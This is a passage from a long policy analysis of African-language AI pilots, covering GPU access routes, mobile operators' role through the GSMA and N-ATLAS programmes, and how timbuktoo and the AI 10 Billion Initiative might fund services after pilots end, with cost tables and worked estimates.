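The B300 has 288 GB of memory, so a single chip could hold a full fine-tuning run for a 14-billion-parameter model, for which the Sunflower team used four H200s. The partners also claim 7.2 exaFLOPS for the cluster, or 144 petaFLOPS per server. That looks like a rating for very low-precision arithmetic, so ordinary training would run much more slowly.

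tech.africa sees electricity as the main constraint, and the host's only listed site has 24 MW of capacity. Eight of these servers in one rack can draw up to 109 kilowatts, according to Goldstuck, so all 50 would need about 0.7 MW before the rest of the cooling, or roughly 3% of the site's supply. Keeping the power on may be harder than finding enough of it.

The alliance of Amini, Foxconn and Bull has only announced its plans. Amini, an AI infrastructure company, is to find customers and install the systems, Foxconn is to supply hardware and modular data centres, and Bull is to contribute its experience of supercomputers. ITWeb Africa's *Sovereign AI data centres to launch in Africa* gives no site, size or date. The alliance wants governments, banks, energy companies and mobile operators to buy and run their own machines, so even if it succeeds, a start-up would have to ask one of those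 owners for time on a machine. A smaller Amini project may be of more immediate use. In September 2025, Amini and two other companies opened Qubit Hub in Nairobi, which offers free local compute, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*.

Smaller providers may suit pilots better than these large projects. Alex Tsado, who co-wrote UNDP's post on the 5% figure, now runs AGH Cloud, which rents out GPUs in Nigeria and elsewhere. One customer was AI BRIDGE, a project by the innovation network AfriLabs to reduce gender bias in African-language data. Its team faced queues of several weeks at foreign cloud companies, prices in dollars, and questions about keeping the data outside Nigeria. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026) reports that AGH Cloud charged about 30% less than the alternatives the team considered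 and that the computing time for training fell from 30 days to 18 hours. Different machines or methods must explain some of that fortyfold difference, but the article does not describe the slower set-up. The lower price and shorter wait are more useful evidence, though they come from a single customer.

Academic teams may soon have other choices. The University of Cape Town says it is setting up a shared GPU platform for researchers across the continent. RENU, Uganda's research and education network, has commissioned a national AI research cloud with Makerere University. Neither is an obvious place for a start-up to host a public service.

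### How the routes compare

The table also includes timbuktoo's compute nodes and GPUs rented abroad at the market price. Some entries, especially the waiting times, are estimates based on the access rules and the cases above.

| Route | Cost to the team | Waiting time | Control of data | Training or serving | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Nothing until the credits run out | Months if no round is open, and possibly a queue for GPUs afterwards | A foreign company holds the data | Both, but credits suit training and short trials | The team pays the list price or moves its model |
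| Leonardo | Nothing | Days for eligible companies; others need a special agreement | The data goes to Italy | Training only | The team must copy out its model and find another host |
| GPUs rented abroad | About $2.65 an hour for an H100 from Spheron | Minutes to weeks | A foreign company holds the data | Both | The service stops when payment stops |
| Commercial clouds in Africa | Few public prices; about 30% less than abroad in one case | Unclear for small customers | The data can stay in the country if the provider has a site there | Both | The service stops when payment stops |
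| timbuktoo nodes | Free to the student teams selected in Zambia | Depends on the next call and on other users | The data can stay on campus | Training and testing; serving only if the host reserves a GPU | The team needs a new host unless the university agrees to continue |

A team can switch compute providers more easily if it has the model's weights, which are its parameters saved as a file. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that file is about 16 GB, small enough to copy in an afternoon on a decent connection. Switching is much harder for a team whose service depends on one provider's software or on a model it cannot download.

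### Own it or rent it

People who argue for more compute in Africa may want computers located there, African control over computing, or both. A foreign company can own a GPU in an African country, and an African company can run its own model on a rented machine in Europe. Hung (2026) and five co-authors examined 46 publicly announced AI infrastructure projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion between 2019 and 2025. Global data-centre operators, large technology companies and development banks dominated the investment. Most of that money could therefore put computers in Africa without giving Africans much say over who uses them.

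The best argument for owning compute is that a public service should not depend on someone who can switch it off for unrelated reasons. Wayan Vota, a founder of the development technology site ICTworks, gives an example in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (2026). He writes that three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, a US export order barred foreigners from using it, and the company shut it down worldwide. Anthropic has since released later Fable models to the public, but a clinic that loses its screening tool even for a few weeks has a serious problem.

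This example makes a better case for owning a model than for owning chips. Users of Fable 5 could reach it only through services that Anthropic could close. A team with its own copy of an open model could have moved to another provider, and a model on a health worker's phone would have kept working. Vota similarly wants African countries to own small models, language data and the means to test them. He dismisses national "superclusters" for training the largest models as mostly a way to sell Nvidia chips. He also notes that owners of GPUs still depend on foreign companies for the next chip and the next security update. That dependence is a real weakness, but it takes longer to cause problems, because a chip already in Lusaka keeps working when an export rule changes.

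Control of data is a stronger reason to keep the hardware at home. US law can oblige American companies to hand over data wherever their servers are, so health records in an American company's data centre in South Africa could still be disclosed under US law. Using a university or a locally owned provider avoids this problem. Control matters a great deal for a tax authority's data but little for a team training on published text or radio broadcasts.

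In *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots*, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, also cites shorter delays, lower costs, jobs, and protection from cut cables and political disputes as benefits of local computing. Lower cost is the most doubtful of these. Marwala argues that sending data around the world is expensive, but a text service sends very little, and by the earlier estimates a lightly used server costs far more than renting. Navon, a Kenyan provider that would benefit from saying otherwise, tells customers in *For every mission* that a large foreign cloud is usually cheaper for undemanding work that can tolerate delay and has no legal need to stay in the country.

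The main reason to rent is that many pilots will fail or turn out to need a different model. A team that has rented 500 GPU-hours for about $1,300 can stop there, while one that has bought a $400,000 server has to find other users for it. Renting also lets a team move to newer chips, though older ones can still be adequate. Crane trained its Luganda models on a type of chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

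Supporters of local compute can reply that the rental price is useful only to customers whom the provider accepts, who have dollars and who don't have to wait in a queue. AI BRIDGE faced both long queues and prices in dollars. Lelapa AI, a South African company that makes small language models, rents GPUs overseas and works when it is night in Silicon Valley to get time on them, according to Vota. These problems are a good reason to have African providers that accept local currency and small orders, but a weaker reason for every country or university to buy its own GPUs, because a shared regional provider could solve most of them at a lower cost per hour.

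Most of the organisations involved favour a mix of local and outside resources. The AI Hub's slogan is "train on European supercompute today, deploy on African compute tomorrow". GSMA has recommended both local infrastructure and donated credits, GPUs and laptops, while UNDP promotes its compute nodes under the heading "Sovereignty is not isolation". A mixed approach makes technical sense because training a model, unlike running a service, can be delayed and done far away.

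Renting or borrowing compute elsewhere doesn't work when the training data must stay in the country. A team that wants to fine-tune a model on hospital records may be unable to send them to Bologna, even if Cineca offers free hours there. For that team, even a small local node could be worth its high cost per hour. Most African-language pilots have no such restriction. They could train on borrowed or rented GPUs now, keep the weights, and leave the scarce local machines to teams that have no alternative.

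## What mobile operators bring

A team that trains a model on borrowed GPUs still has to get the model to people, many of whom have no smartphone, bank card or mobile data. Mobile operators already reach and bill these people, and they could give a pilot several things that UNDP lacks.

### Channels, customers and data

Mobile broadband covers 91% of Africans, but nearly 1 billion people within its reach do not use mobile internet, according to WeeTracker's *Mobile Coverage Reaches 91% Of Africans Yet 1 Billion Remain Offline* (2026), which summarises a GSMA report. That leaves fewer than half a billion users. Okonji's figure of 700 million for 4G, 5G and fibre is much higher, perhaps because one figure counts people and the other counts connections.

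An AI service for people without mobile internet has to work through ordinary calls, text messages or USSD, the menus that appear when someone dials a code such as \*123#. A text message holds 160 characters, but only 70 if it includes a letter outside the basic alphabet, such as the Yoruba ẹ or the Hausa ɗ. A 300-character answer could therefore take two messages in English and five in Yoruba. A USSD screen holds about 180 characters and the session soon times out, so USSD works better for choosing from a list than for asking a question.

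Operators can also collect very small payments, either by deducting them from prepaid airtime or through mobile money. Their call centres repeatedly answer the same questions about balances and SIM cards in several languages, so an operator could be a start-up's first paying customer. Recordings of those calls are also valuable because they contain everyday speech at telephone quality, which is hard to find for most African languages. However, someone has to transcribe them, and the callers may never have agreed to this use.

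Operators can also supply connections, and MTN has data-centre space too. Africell's January 2026 agreement with UNDP covers connections for UniPods in Sierra Leone and The Gambia. UNDP also announced joint programmes based on the courses in robotics, business and digital skills that Africell's foundation already teaches. A fast connection saves an AI team time. Downloading the 16 GB file of an 8-billion-parameter model takes nearly two hours at 20 megabits a second and about 11 minutes at 200. The agreement includes no GPUs, and UNDP doesn't specify how much data Africell will provide or for how long.

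### Putting a voice assistant on a network

Researchers working on African speech data describe the next challenge as moving from "isolated demos" to real platforms (NTU Singapore, 2025). For example, a start-up might have a Hausa farming assistant that works well on a laptop and want farmers in northern Nigeria to be able to phone it.

An AI phone service for farmers needs a short number that people can remember. Getting one usually requires the regulator's approval and a separate agreement with each operator. If only one operator agrees, farmers on other networks may be unable to call. Making these arrangements can delay a pilot by months, even if its model is excellent.

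When a farmer calls, the network carries her voice to the start-up's server, where a speech recogniser turns it into text. A traditional phone call has 8,000 sound samples a second, half as many as Whisper is designed for, and loses the high frequencies that help to distinguish *s* from *f*. The recogniser will therefore perform worse on real calls than in tests on clear recordings. *N-ATLaS-LLM*, Awarri Technologies' documentation for a set of Nigerian models that includes a Hausa speech recogniser, lists noise, regional accents, children's speech and switching between languages as known weaknesses.

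If a speech recogniser gets 10% of words wrong and the errors are independent, it transcribes only 35% of ten-word questions without a mistake. At the 39.7% error rate that Hu and colleagues measured on Ugandan recordings, it would transcribe almost none correctly, although a language model can often guess the meaning from the remaining words. Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI* describes PazaBench, a Microsoft benchmark that covers speech recognition in 39 African languages and started with results for 52 models. PazaBench can help a team choose a recogniser, but the team still has to test that recogniser on calls from its own users.

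The assistant then has to find the right answer. In Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB*, a test of educational questions in Swahili, the best model answered about 45% incorrectly, and a model adapted for the region did not always beat a general one. For farming advice, a safer design would have the model choose among answers that agronomists have already approved. It could still choose the wrong one, and a wrong pesticide dose can ruin a crop, so callers need some way to reach a person. The operator has call-centre staff, but they are unlikely to know much about pesticides.

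Next, a text-to-speech model reads the answer aloud. N-ATLAS has no such model, so the start-up would have to find or train one. Standard Hausa spelling doesn't mark tone or vowel length, and a model that gets these wrong can say a different word. Delay is another risk. If detecting that the caller has finished, transcribing the question, choosing an answer and producing the speech each take one second, the farmer hears four seconds of silence and may hang up.

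A launch can also overload the service. If a radio presenter reads out the number and 200 people call within five minutes, many of them will not get through to a server that can handle 20 calls at once.

Operators could also carry calls free, which could save a successful voice pilot more money than donated GPUs could. Suppose 1,000 farmers each make a three-minute call every day, and the start-up pays the operator an assumed 2 cents a minute. The calls would cost about $22,000 a year, nearly as much as the $26,000 for a GPU that is always on. With 10,000 farmers, the calls would cost about $220,000 a year, while spending on GPUs would probably grow more slowly because one chip can serve several callers at once.

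### The GSMA's language-model programme

The GSMA was working on African language models well before it signed with UNDP. It led a feasibility study with its regional members, which found that African-led models were "both technically feasible and economically viable" as long as companies and other groups shared the work and the investment. The GSMA reported this conclusion in October 2025 without giving costs or expected revenue. Small teams such as Sunflower's have built useful models cheaply, which makes the technical claim easy to accept. The claim of economic viability needs more evidence, particularly because the GSMA was proposing to lead the shared effort that the study recommended.

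The announcement launched a coalition of six operators: Airtel, Axian Telecom, Ethio Telecom, MTN, Orange and Vodacom. Cassava also joined, along with AI companies and research groups including Awarri, Lelapa AI, Pawa AI, Qhala and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The members planned working groups on data, compute, talent and policy.

Two months later, the terms of reference from GSMA (2025) set out a 12-month pilot running until MWC Kigali 2026, the GSMA's African trade fair. They added a group to promote adoption and commercial pilots, and made policy a concern of all the groups. The compute group was to "identify and address barriers" to using compute for training and inference, which does not commit anyone to supply GPU-hours.

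The programme's most visible result is a Swahili model. In its *Mobile Innovation Report 2026* (2026), the GSMA promised four models for MWC Barcelona in March, covering Swahili, Zulu, Xhosa and "pan-Africa" dialects. Tech-ish's *GSMA Launches Swahili AI Reasoning Model at MWC 2026* (2026) and Techpoint Africa both describe a demonstration of only the Swahili model, which the coalition developed with MeetKai Zambia. The other three may have been late, or the GSMA may have shown them with less publicity.

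The Swahili model can search the web, analyse text in Swahili and English, and produce business plans and spreadsheets, according to TechAfrica News' *AXIAN Telecom Showcases First Swahili-Native Reasoning AI at MWC Barcelona 2026* (2026). Axian took part in the demonstration, but the article does not explain what the company contributed to the model. It also gives no test scores, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning directly in Swahili produced better answers than translating from English. MeetKai began in Los Angeles in 2018, which is slightly at odds with the programme's slogan, "In Africa, By Africa, For Africa", although the terms of reference allow outsiders to take part.

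In April 2026 the programme released CommonLingua, a small model with 2 million parameters that identifies the language of a text. People who collect training data need this because existing tools often label African text as English or French. GSMA (2026) and its partner Pleias, an AI company, report that CommonLingua covers 334 languages, 61 of them African, and was right 83% of the time on a new benchmark, more than 10 percentage points better than leading alternatives. At the reported speeds, one GPU could sort a million texts in under six minutes, and an ordinary processor could do it in about 14 hours. At that accuracy, roughly one text in six would get the wrong label, so a team working on a rare language would need speakers to check a sample.

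The talent group has published GSMA's *AI Talent in Africa*, a 171-page report on the supply of and demand for AI skills in 48 countries. It finds that the continent has too few people who can test AI systems and keep them running, compared with the number who specialise in language. The Hausa farming line would need these testing and maintenance skills after its launch. The report also sets a target of ten regional compute centres and subsidised GPUs for 5,000 developers a year by 2030.

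None of these three products gives an outside team GPU time. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center may be a better source for the GSMA. The GSMA's innovation report describes how the center helped Qazcode, a subsidiary of the mobile group VEON, build a 70-billion-parameter Kazakh model in nine months. An AI tutor already uses the model. The GSMA presents its African programme as a successor to this project and mentions "access to advanced compute" as one of its ingredients. The GSMA could ask the center to help UNDP's pilots in the same way, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

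### N-ATLAS

In September 2025, Nigeria's government released N-ATLAS, a text model and four speech recognisers, for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics developed it with Awarri, a Nigerian company. The original plan included more languages. Nairametrics' *Nigeria's N-ATLAS shows Africa is shaping global AI, says Minister Tijani* (2025) reports that when the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, announced it in April 2024, he promised five languages with little existing data, plus accented English.

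Both parts started from foreign models. Open Source For You's *Nigeria Unveils Open Source N-ATLAS AI Model To Champion African Languages* (2025) reports that the text model is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and that the speech recognisers are based on OpenAI's Whisper Small. Awarri fine-tuned the text model on about 392 million tokens of instructions and answers, with roughly 200,000 examples in each Nigerian language and 318,000 in English. By the training formula, one pass through this data takes about 13 GPU-hours, or $40. Preparing the data probably took far more work, since the developers translated existing examples with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, generated others from Nigerian news sites, and had people check and correct the translations.

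The table compares Awarri's ratings by human judges with an outside test, *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025). The test scores are averages, out of 100, for seven kinds of task, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension. For the scores in the last column, each question came with five worked examples, or seven for mathematics.

| Language | Human rating of N-ATLAS, out of 5 | Llama 3 | N-ATLAS | N-ATLAS with examples |
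|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.21 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Hausa | 3.98 | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Igbo | 3.87 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Yoruba | 2.69 | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped. With examples, N-ATLAS did about as well in Hausa as the original Llama 3 did in English without them. However, Llama 3 dates from 2024, so beating it does not show that N-ATLAS is better than current models. The human ratings are also less reliable than they look. The Hausa ratings come from only 140 evaluations and include a perfect 5.00 for usefulness alongside 1.11 for bias and fairness.

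N-ATLAS is more promising for directing callers to prepared answers than for answering freely, a difference that is not visible in its average scores. When given examples, it correctly sorted 70% of Hausa requests into about 40 categories, such as paying a bill. At that rate, a phone service would misdirect three in ten Hausa callers, before counting any speech-recognition errors. In Yoruba, N-ATLAS answered only 39% of reading-comprehension questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%.

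The licence is an obstacle too. Awarri Technologies calls it open source, but it allows free use only up to 1,000 active users in any 30 days. Beyond that, a service needs a commercial licence from the company and the ministry. The cap also covers modified versions, so a team can't avoid it by fine-tuning N-ATLAS further. Nigeria's larger operators have tens of millions of customers, so a single text message advertising the farming line could take it past the limit. A start-up should agree on the price of a commercial licence before it launches, while it can still switch to another model.

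N-ATLAS does not appear to have many users yet. Hugging Face, the website that distributes the text model, showed 259 downloads in a month and no hosting company offering the model as a ready-made service. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one copy can serve many people.

### ATLAS Umoja AI

In July 2026 the GSMA and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched ATLAS Umoja AI ("umoja" is Swahili for unity) with Awarri, Pawa AI, Zindi and Mozisha. The founders plan to share datasets, expertise and good practice, and to help develop African-language AI alongside each country's own programme. Tijani said that the vision behind N-ATLAS had evolved into the new initiative (GSMA, 2026), and Awarri's founder offered to contribute lessons from N-ATLAS. Neither said that the five countries would use the N-ATLAS model itself, which supports no major language of Kenya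 or Namibia except English.

TelecomTV's *The African Telecoms Union announced the Abuja Ministerial Declaration* (2026) calls the initiative "GSMA-led", and the initiative seems to have absorbed the earlier programme. According to GSMA's *The African AI Language Models project*, all the project's activities have moved to the ATLAS Umoja AI website. The change brings in governments, which own useful records and could become customers. But the launch announcement names no individual operator as a founder, and it is unclear what the six operators have agreed to do under the new arrangement.

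The initiative would be a natural partner for UNDP's pilots. Kenya and Togo have solar-powered computing from UNDP, and Nigeria has the AI UniPod in Lagos. But the GSMA's launch announcement mentions neither UNDP nor a budget, and the two organisations signed their own agreement ten weeks later.

### How operators use AI themselves

A GSMA report from June 2026 found that African operators were using AI in a growing range of internal functions. These include network optimisation and predictive maintenance, which means repairing equipment before it fails (Whitehead, 2026, *African Mobile Operators Move AI From Strategy to Deployment, GSMA Report Finds*), as well as customer service and new digital services (GSMA, *Mobile technologies contributed $240 billion to Africa's economy in 2025*).

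Most of the internal uses, such as predicting when a battery will fail, offer little to a language start-up because they don't involve processing languages such as Hausa. Customer service is a better opportunity. An operator can measure how many calls an assistant handles without human help and compare its cost with that of human agents, so it has a clear reason to keep paying for one that works. The operator also has enough skilled staff to judge the product, and it may decide to build its own.

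### What operators stand to gain

The GSMA argues that operators' interests largely coincide with the public's. People have more reason to go online when a service works in their language, and the operator gains customers. At the ATLAS Umoja launch, the GSMA's Angela Wamola said such services would help with two major barriers, digital literacy and the lack of local content. According to Techpoint Africa, the GSMA also argues that AI in local languages would expand the market for digital services and help raise mobile's contribution to Africa's economy from $240 billion in 2025 to $290 billion in 2030. The GSMA does not appear to have estimated how much of that increase would come from local-language AI alone.

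Language is only one of the barriers. A GSMA roadmap for getting a billion Africans online, described in Tanner's *GSMA and PDAA release roadmap to narrow Africa's mobile internet divide*, lists affordable smartphones, digital skills and safe services alongside local content. The roadmap prioritizes moving people from older phones to 4G and 5G smartphones, which would bring operators more data traffic. A service for basic phones could help people sooner, but an operator that expects those phones to disappear might not think it worth the effort.

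Operators strongly influence the GSMA's decisions. In November 2026 the GSMA re-elected Gopal Vittal of Bharti Airtel as chair, with the heads of MTN and Vodafone as his deputies (Pham, *GSMA re-elects Airtel's Gopal Vittal as chair*). Vodafone owns most of Vodacom, so companies behind three of the six operators in the language coalition hold the top posts. This is normal for a trade body and could help a pilot that impresses those companies, but it would make it difficult for the GSMA to side with a start-up in a dispute with one of them.

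Operators' control over user data is a serious concern. An operator knows who called a service, when and roughly where from, and most African countries require people to register their SIM cards under their real names. The list of people who called a line about HIV is sensitive even if nobody records the calls. An operator that also runs the assistant could combine callers' questions with their payment records, for instance to decide who gets a loan. A start-up might be just as careless, but it would usually know less about each caller.

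Start-ups also risk depending on one operator. If the operator owns the number, collects the payments and holds the recordings, a start-up that leaves loses its callers, its income and the data it needs to improve its model. The operator could then demand a larger share of the revenue or launch a rival service. A start-up might reasonably accept these risks in return for free calls and millions of potential users, especially during a short pilot. However, its bargaining position weakens as more callers learn the number.

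The GSMA's Open Gateway programme could make switching between operators easier. Its members offer developers standard software connections to their networks, so a program written for one operator should need few changes to work with another. A start-up still needs each operator's consent and a contract.

### Documented safeguards

The language programme's terms of reference require every participant to be a GSMA member or sign an agreement that includes a data-protection clause. This requirement covers data that participants handle in the programme, but it is less clear whether it would protect someone who calls a pilot service on an operator's network. National laws, such as Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023, would still apply. The N-ATLAS licence also prohibits surveillance, discriminatory profiling and the unauthorised collection of personal data, and the government and Awarri can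 withdraw the right to use the models from anyone who breaks its terms.

Under the terms, commercial models are "to be researched but not discussed" in the working groups. The GSMA gives no reason, but competition law is a likely one, since rival operators should not agree on prices or on what they will pay suppliers. The rule gives start-ups some protection against operators acting together, but it also prevents the working groups from producing a standard contract with a fair revenue share, so each start-up has to negotiate alone with a much larger company.

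A start-up could ask for non-exclusive terms, a phone number that works on every network, ownership of its model's weights, and several months' notice before the operator ends the service. It would also need a rule on who may keep the recordings and use them for training. Tanner's summary of the UNDP–GSMA agreement mentions none of these protections. UNDP is probably in the best position to press for them, because it could make them a condition of providing compute for a pilot, before the start-up has any callers to lose.

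## Who pays when a pilot ends

A start-up can negotiate good terms with an operator and still have to close its service because nobody pays to run it. Grants and cloud credits cover a fixed period or amount, but the team has to pay for the GPU, salaries and repairs for as long as people use the service. UNDP and the GSMA have not committed to covering these costs.

### How a working pilot can close

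Suppose a donor funds a team for 18 months to build an advice line for a health ministry's nurses. By month 15 the team can show that nurses use the line and that its answers are good, and the ministry wants to keep it. But the ministry settled its next annual budget in month 12, before it saw any results, and cannot pay until month 25, so the team has no income for six months. Its engineer, whose contract ends with the grant, has probably started looking for another job well before then.

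Popularity can make this worse, because each new user adds to the bill for messages or calls. While the donor is paying, the team may also learn very little about whether anyone else would pay.

When a UniPod offers free use of a GPU, the host university pays for it. By the earlier estimate of $300,000 a year for an eight-GPU server, each GPU costs the university about $37,500 a year in purchase, power, repairs and staff. That is more than the $26,000 a year it costs to rent one, and the free service still depends on the university's budget.

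### A yearly budget

The budget below is for a small service that answers questions by text message in one African language. The GPU figure is the earlier estimate for one always-on chip at $3 an hour. The other figures are assumptions, and salaries in particular vary widely between countries.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| One rented GPU | $26,000 |
| An engineer | $20,000 |
| A specialist who checks answers and handles complaints | $12,000 |
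| Testing and updating the model, including paid speakers of the language | $6,000 |
| Office power, internet and repairs | $5,000 |
| Phone number, accounts and legal fees | $3,000 |
| Total before messages | $72,000 |

For the price, one precedent is Mobihealth, a Nigerian company that offers medical consultations at a distance and has received support from timbuktoo. It has a plan at $1 a month, according to UNDP's *Doing More with Less* (2026). Suppose the text service charges the same, the operator keeps 30 cents for billing, and ten answers a month cost 2 cents each to send. The team is left with 50 cents per user per month, or $6 a year:

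paying users needed = $72,000 ÷ $6 = 12,000

If one in twenty people who try the service goes on to pay, 240,000 people have to try it. A start-up would struggle to reach that many without an operator's help. The result also depends heavily on the operator's terms.

| Situation | Fixed costs | Team keeps per user per month | Paying users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $72,000 | $0.50 | 12,000 |
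| Operator keeps half the price | $72,000 | $0.30 | 20,000 |
| Operator sends the messages free | $72,000 | $0.70 | about 8,600 |
| Four services share the GPU | $52,500 | $0.50 | 8,750 |
| Somebody donates the GPU permanently | $46,000 | $0.50 | about 7,700 |

Even if compute were free forever, the team would need nearly two-thirds as many paying users, because the two salaries together cost more than the GPU. Sharing the GPU would achieve most of the same saving. That should be easy at this scale, since 12,000 users each asking ten questions a month would use a GPU for less than 15 minutes a day.

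Voice is much harder to pay for. At the 2 cents a minute assumed earlier, a farmer who makes a three-minute call every day costs the team $1.83 a month. At a price of $1, the service would lose money on every such caller, so adding more of them would increase the loss.

Many of the people these tools are for can't pay even $1 a month, so a ministry may have to pay for them. To serve the same 12,000 people for free, the team would need a contract of about $101,000 a year ($72,000 plus $28,800 for messages), or $8.40 a person. For 50,000 people it would need $192,000 a year, or $3.84 a person, mostly for messages.

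A contract of this size is small for a government. According to UNDP, African tax revenue was $479.7 billion in 2023 and development aid to the continent was $73.6 billion, so public budgets could be a much larger source of money than donors. However, a health ministry has to weigh the advice line against medicines and nurses' pay. It may also pay late, and a six-month delay would leave the team about $50,000 short, roughly the same as the budget gap in the example above.

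### Grants from the GSMA

The GSMA runs a grant programme for this kind of company, the Innovation Fund for Impactful AI, with money from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Applications opened on 29 January 2025 for grants of £100,000 to £250,000 over 15 to 18 months, according to ITWeb Africa's *GSMA launches fund to accelerate Africa’s AI agenda*. That is $130,000 to $325,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. A team that spent its whole grant on running the 12,000-user service could keep it going for 15 months to a little over three years. But the grants are mainly for improving and extending products, so most teams will have much less to spend on running costs.

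The fund is open to for-profit companies in Africa, the Pacific, and South and Southeast Asia. GSMA reports 625 applications from 40 countries and names the first eight grantees, with more to follow. Five of the eight work in Africa:

- Kola Market, in Ghana, helps small shops to manage their stock and obtain finance, through WhatsApp, text messages and voice.
- Metaschool AI, also in Ghana, tutors pupils for national exams and plans to reach basic phones through USSD and text messages.
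- DeepEcho, in Morocco, helps midwives to carry out ultrasound scans and is building an app that works offline.
- ToumAI, also in Morocco, is developing a voice interface in local Arabic and Berber dialects that runs entirely on a cheap smartphone.
- Cherehani Labs, in Kenya, runs solar-powered veterinary laboratories and uses AI to interpret their results.

Some of these companies have a plausible customer. Cherehani Labs could charge for tests, and ToumAI could sell its interface to banks that want to serve customers who don't read. DeepEcho is working in public health centres, so its future probably depends on the health authorities. Metaschool looks harder to sustain if the rural pupils it wants to reach, or their schools, have to pay for it. The offline tools avoid the largest item in the budget above.

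The GSMA also gives grantees advice on their business models and introductions to operators and public bodies, which could matter more than the money once the grant ends. It has not reported results for the eight grantees, and it may be too early to do so. The announcement is undated but seems to come from late 2025, in which case 18-month grants would run into 2027.

Grants of this kind are becoming scarcer. In its April brief, UNDP notes that Britain has cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, and estimates that global aid fell by $73 billion, or about a third, between 2023 and the end of 2025. That estimate may be too high, since UNDP also cites an OECD projection that suggests a smaller decline, of 9–17% in 2025. Either way, the people running a pilot would be unwise to count on a second British grant.

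### What timbuktoo has raised

UNDP's timbuktoo programme, launched in Davos in January 2024, relies more on investment than on grants to reach its $1 billion target. UNDP's chief innovation officer for Africa explained the design in TechCabal's *How Timbuktoo, the UNDP-backed $1bn innovation fund will work* (2024). Funders willing to accept a high risk of loss would put up $350 million, which would attract $650 million from private investors. UNDP's *Sparking Africa's Startup Revolution* (2025) gives the same split.

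At the launch, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, made the first public commitment, which was $3 million. That is 0.3% of the target and less than 1% of the high-risk portion that has to come first.

UNDP does not appear to have published a total since then. Eighteen months after Davos, *The Timbuktoo Initiative* (Neto, 2025), a speech by the head of UNDP's policy bureau, still described UNDP as "targeting" $1 billion and asked governments, foundations and companies to contribute. The April 2026 brief also appeals for investment and does not say how much has been raised.

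A broader count comes to roughly $30 million, or 3% of the $1 billion target. It includes UNDP's spending on Togo's UniPod and on solar power for computing, the reported cost of Senegal's UniPod, Nigeria's spending on its own UniPods, and Rwanda's $3 million. The true amount is probably larger, because the budgets of most UniPods are not public. But spending on a building in Lomé does not help a start-up pay its GPU bill, and UNDP has not made clear whether it counts such spending towards the target.

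UNDP has disclosed more about the programme's activity. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says the programme supported 120 start-ups from more than 40 countries and launched three hubs. By May 2025 there were four working hubs and more than 150 start-ups, according to UNDP's *Building the Future* (2025). The programme is therefore reaching companies, though by then UNDP had raised its goal to supporting 10,000 start-ups and turning 1,000 of them into large businesses.

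Some of the other claims about timbuktoo are hard to reconcile. In the April brief, UNDP credits it with a "1:9 leverage ratio", meaning nine private dollars for each public dollar, but the fund's design calls for fewer than two private dollars for each public one. UNDP also expects 10 million jobs, while a worked example in the same brief has 1,000 start-ups creating 50 jobs each, or 50,000 in all. Almost all of the 10 million jobs would have to come from indirect effects.

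The type of funding matters as much as the amount. TechCabal reports that up to $800 million could go to venture capital firms in eight countries, and these firms would buy shares in young companies. Such investors need companies that can grow many times over. The text service above merely breaks even at 12,000 users, and a free line for a health ministry may never make a profit. Neto also mentions grants and loans for working capital, the money a business needs to pay its bills before its customers pay. Those would suit a pilot better, and a fairly small loan could keep a team running during a ministry's budget gap.

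### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

UNDP also plans to raise a much larger sum with the African Development Bank (AfDB), which lends to African governments and companies. The two launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at the Nairobi AI Forum on 9–10 February 2026. AfDB's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) says the partnership "seeks to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035" for data, compute, skills and new businesses. At the launch, the bank was still looking for the money and planned to spend the next ten months on a roadshow to find partners. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026) calls the event a "co-design launch", which suggests the partners had yet to agree on much of the design.

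African Business' *Africa Unveils $10bn AI Plan to Power Digital Transformation* (2026) reports that a central objective of the initiative is to help countries move from isolated pilots to large-scale use. A pilot that has run out of grants would fit that aim.

A UNDP delegation visited the AfDB in Abidjan from 5 to 7 October, and UNDP (2026) announced a three-stage plan for each country. The partners will first study where AI could raise productivity, then prepare public and private projects for financing, and finally bring governments and investors together to pay for them. Work will begin in five countries, which the announcement does not name, and extend to twenty by the end of 2027.

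Neither organisation committed a sum. UNDP writes that the capital "already exists" among governments, development banks and private investors and needs "a shared focus". The initiative will contribute by "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, in the English wording. The AfDB's French text, republished in allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026), refers to mobilising the money instead. The English wording is looser and could allow the partners to count money that a government had already planned to spend on AI.

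The job forecast has also changed. The AfDB expected up to 40 million jobs in February, the Italian embassy reported up to 45 million, and the October figure is 25 million. Even with the lowest figure, the $10 billion works out to $400 per job, so the partners must be counting jobs that might follow from wider use of AI rather than jobs the money would pay for directly.

No funded project seems to have followed by early December. In November the AfDB warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the worldwide boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*). The same month, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Despite its similar name, the fund is separate from the AI 10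 Billion Initiative, and both are only proposals.

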